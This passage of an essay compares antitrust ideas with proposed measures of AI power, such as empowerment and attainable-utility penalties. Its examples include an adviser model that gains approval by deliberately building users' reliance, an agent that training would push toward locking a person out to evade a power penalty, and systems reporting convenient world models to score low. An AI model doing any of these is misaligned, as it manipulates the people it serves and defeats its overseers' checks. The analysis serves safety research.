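These AI papers contain little about antitrust. Oberman compares an adviser that builds up reliance to a firm that uses low prices to win customers who will find it hard to leave, then exploits them. He also mentions economic work on regulating monopolies. Akimitsu repeats economists' warnings against inferring market power directly from concentration, but applies them to the companies that supply AI, not to the systems themselves. The other comparisons below are inferences from the antitrust record. The AI papers describe some of the mechanisms, but none of them tests whether antitrust lessons improve a measure of AI power.

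### A baseline the system has already changed

The cellophane fallacy was to judge du Pont's power from a price that its power may already have raised. AUP has a similar weakness because it compares each action with doing nothing from the present state. After the agent has locked the door, doing nothing leaves it locked, so the agent receives no penalty for keeping the person in. If someone gave the agent a key, AUP could even count unlocking the door as a change and penalize it.

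Oberman finds a related fault in a safety check on advice. In his model, a person follows the system's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. No message can shift behaviour by more than ε, so a check that uses the current ε as its limit will pass every message. The limit also rises as the person comes to rely on the system.

The obvious remedy is to compare what the person can do with the system to what they could do before it arrived, but that baseline also becomes less reliable. Suppose a driver could once find her way to eight places but, after a year of following an assistant's directions, can find only two alone. With the assistant, she can still reach all eight. The assistant adds 2 bits to what she can now do alone, but nothing to what she could do originally. Oberman uses a fixed baseline and acknowledges that it leaves out this loss of skill.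 The lesson from du Pont therefore applies well here, as does the difficulty of estimating what the world would be like without that power.

### Who draws the boundary

Companies tend to propose market definitions that make their shares low. An AI developer that had to report its system's power would have a similar reason to choose observations and goals that gave a low score. For example, empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 0 if the developer recorded only which room the agent was in, and would rise to 4 bits if the developer divided each of the agent's four cells into four squares.

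Comparing scores before and after an action removes some of this freedom, since dividing every cell in the same way adds 2 bits to both scores. But leaving out the door changes the result in a way that subtraction cannot correct. The hypothetical monopolist test rules out some candidate markets, but no accepted test does the same for the boundary of an AI system's world.

The problem is worse if the system itself measures power. Heitzig and Potham warn in their 2026 paper that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, particularly of how people behave. A system might score well by wrongly predicting that people could still get what they wanted. The antitrust safeguard of having someone else set the method before anyone sees the scores seems worth copying.

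### Power that nobody has used

A monopolist may keep its price low for years, so an American court refused to treat the low price of Windows as proof that Microsoft lacked power. A low effective empowerment score doesn't prove that an agent lacks power either. Because I(A; O) can never exceed the uncertainty about the agent's actions, an agent that always does the same thing scores 0, whatever else it could do.

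Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of which has a key. They write that the agent with the key scores higher even if it chooses not to leave. That is true under the original definition, which takes a maximum, but under the formula for effective empowerment, a key that the agent never tries adds nothing to its score.

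Measures of human power differ on this point too. Heitzig and Potham calculate what people can attain given how the AI system is expected to behave, so a person whose door the system would never lock keeps all 3 bits. Oberman assumes the system does the worst it could, so the same person has already lost them. He draws on the republican idea that someone is unfree if another person can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind.

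Measuring a system's power by the worst it could do is safer when nobody fully trusts the system, but it can make almost any useful system look dangerous. For example, an assistant with permission to edit a company's files could delete them all. How much power this gives it depends on whether someone would notice and restore the files in time, much as a monopolist's power depends on how quickly rivals can enter the market. Antitrust therefore supports counting power that a system has but doesn't use, as long as the measure accounts for how quickly people could respond.

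### Level and change

For mergers, the rise in the HHI is usually a better guide to harm than its level, but the reason does not apply to AI. The result comes from models of pricing, and a merger is a single event with a clear before and after, whereas an AI system may gain power in many small steps. If a rule ignored gains below 0.1 bits per action, a hundred actions could add almost 10 bits without a penalty. Measuring only the change would also miss a system that had too much power to begin with.

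Checking the level only once is no better. In Oberman's model, a message designed to build reliance raises ε by a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1. If reliance does not fade,

new ε = ε + η·(1 − ε)

Suppose η is 0.01, each message that builds reliance lowers the adviser's immediate approval by 0.1, and each unit of reliance adds 1 to approval in every later round. The adviser discounts approval by 5 percent a round. In a session of 15 rounds, sending such a message at the start adds about 0.097 in discounted later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds about 0.102, so the adviser's best strategy is to start building reliance. A test at launch would find no reliance in either case.

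Oberman shows that wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive, and that an outside limit on ε bounds how much the person's guarantees can shrink from then on. Neither reverses harm already done. A regulator would so need to monitor both the level and the change for as long as a system is in use, which is closer to supervising a dominant firm than to reviewing a merger.

### One lever or many copies

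The lever resembles the smoke alarm sensor that accounted for only 2 percent of an industry's revenue. It adds at most 1 bit to what the agent can bring about, since the door is either open or locked, but it can take 3 bits from the person. A count of the agent's options gives no extra weight to an option that others depend on. It also helps to ask, as courts do about essential inputs, whether there is an alternative. If the person has a second door to the same cells, the lever takes nothing from them.

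Copies of a system can also have power together that none of them has alone. If the door locks only when two agents pull separate levers at once, neither can affect it while the other does nothing. Together they have 1 bit of influence over the door, but their separate scores add up to 0. The HHI has a similar flaw, because it treats colluding firms as independent competitors. Compute thresholds don't capture this joint power either, because training a model takes the same number of operations whether its owner runs one copy or a million.

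Antitrust authorities combine the shares of companies under one owner, and a regulator could similarly combine copies of an AI system under one operator. It would be harder to decide whether separately owned copies of the same model should be counted together, since they might behave alike without any agreement. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the collective power of groups of people by the goals they could attain together. It seems mathematically possible to apply this measure to groups of AI systems, but the number of groups doubles with each system added.

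### Power over whom

An AI assistant can help its user while harming bystanders, much as a payment card can benefit its holders at the expense of people who pay cash. Yang and colleagues simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the set-up.

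They also proved that this must happen if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander so much more often than the reference assistant does that the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. One cause is a bottleneck that the assistant controls, such as a corridor it can block with a box. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and how often they did harm depended heavily on their objective. The simulated bystanders could not learn to work around the assistant, as real people might. The paper's definition counts any loss, so the percentages do not measure how serious the losses were.

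A measure that includes everyone still has to weigh one person's losses against other people's gains. Suppose several people have 3 bits each under Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ξ equal to 1. If the AI system locks one of them in, no gain to seven others could make up for it, but gains to eight others could if each ended up with more than 6 bits. As with the beekeepers who sold to the online shop, the answer depends on a judgment about whose losses matter and by how much. The axioms make that judgment explicit, but someone still has to choose ξ.

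### When the measure becomes a target

The biggest difference from antitrust is in how people use the number, and a proxy good enough for deciding where to investigate may be unsafe as a training penalty. Crossing an HHI or dominance threshold usually opens an inquiry, in which the firm can explain its share and a judge can look at other evidence. A training penalty applies automatically, millions of times, and training favours whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour that exploits gaps in the measure. If the penalty is on the agent's own empowerment, the agent is penalised for getting a key to another corridor but not for pulling the lever to keep a person out of its way, so training would push it towards the lever. Companies also adapt to thresholds, for example by selling just enough shops to get a merger approved, but an agency can reject the sale if the buyer looks weak. Heitzig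 and Potham try to reduce the danger by having the system favour actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. This limits how hard the system exploits an error in the measure, but it also makes the system less reliable at protecting people when the measure is right.
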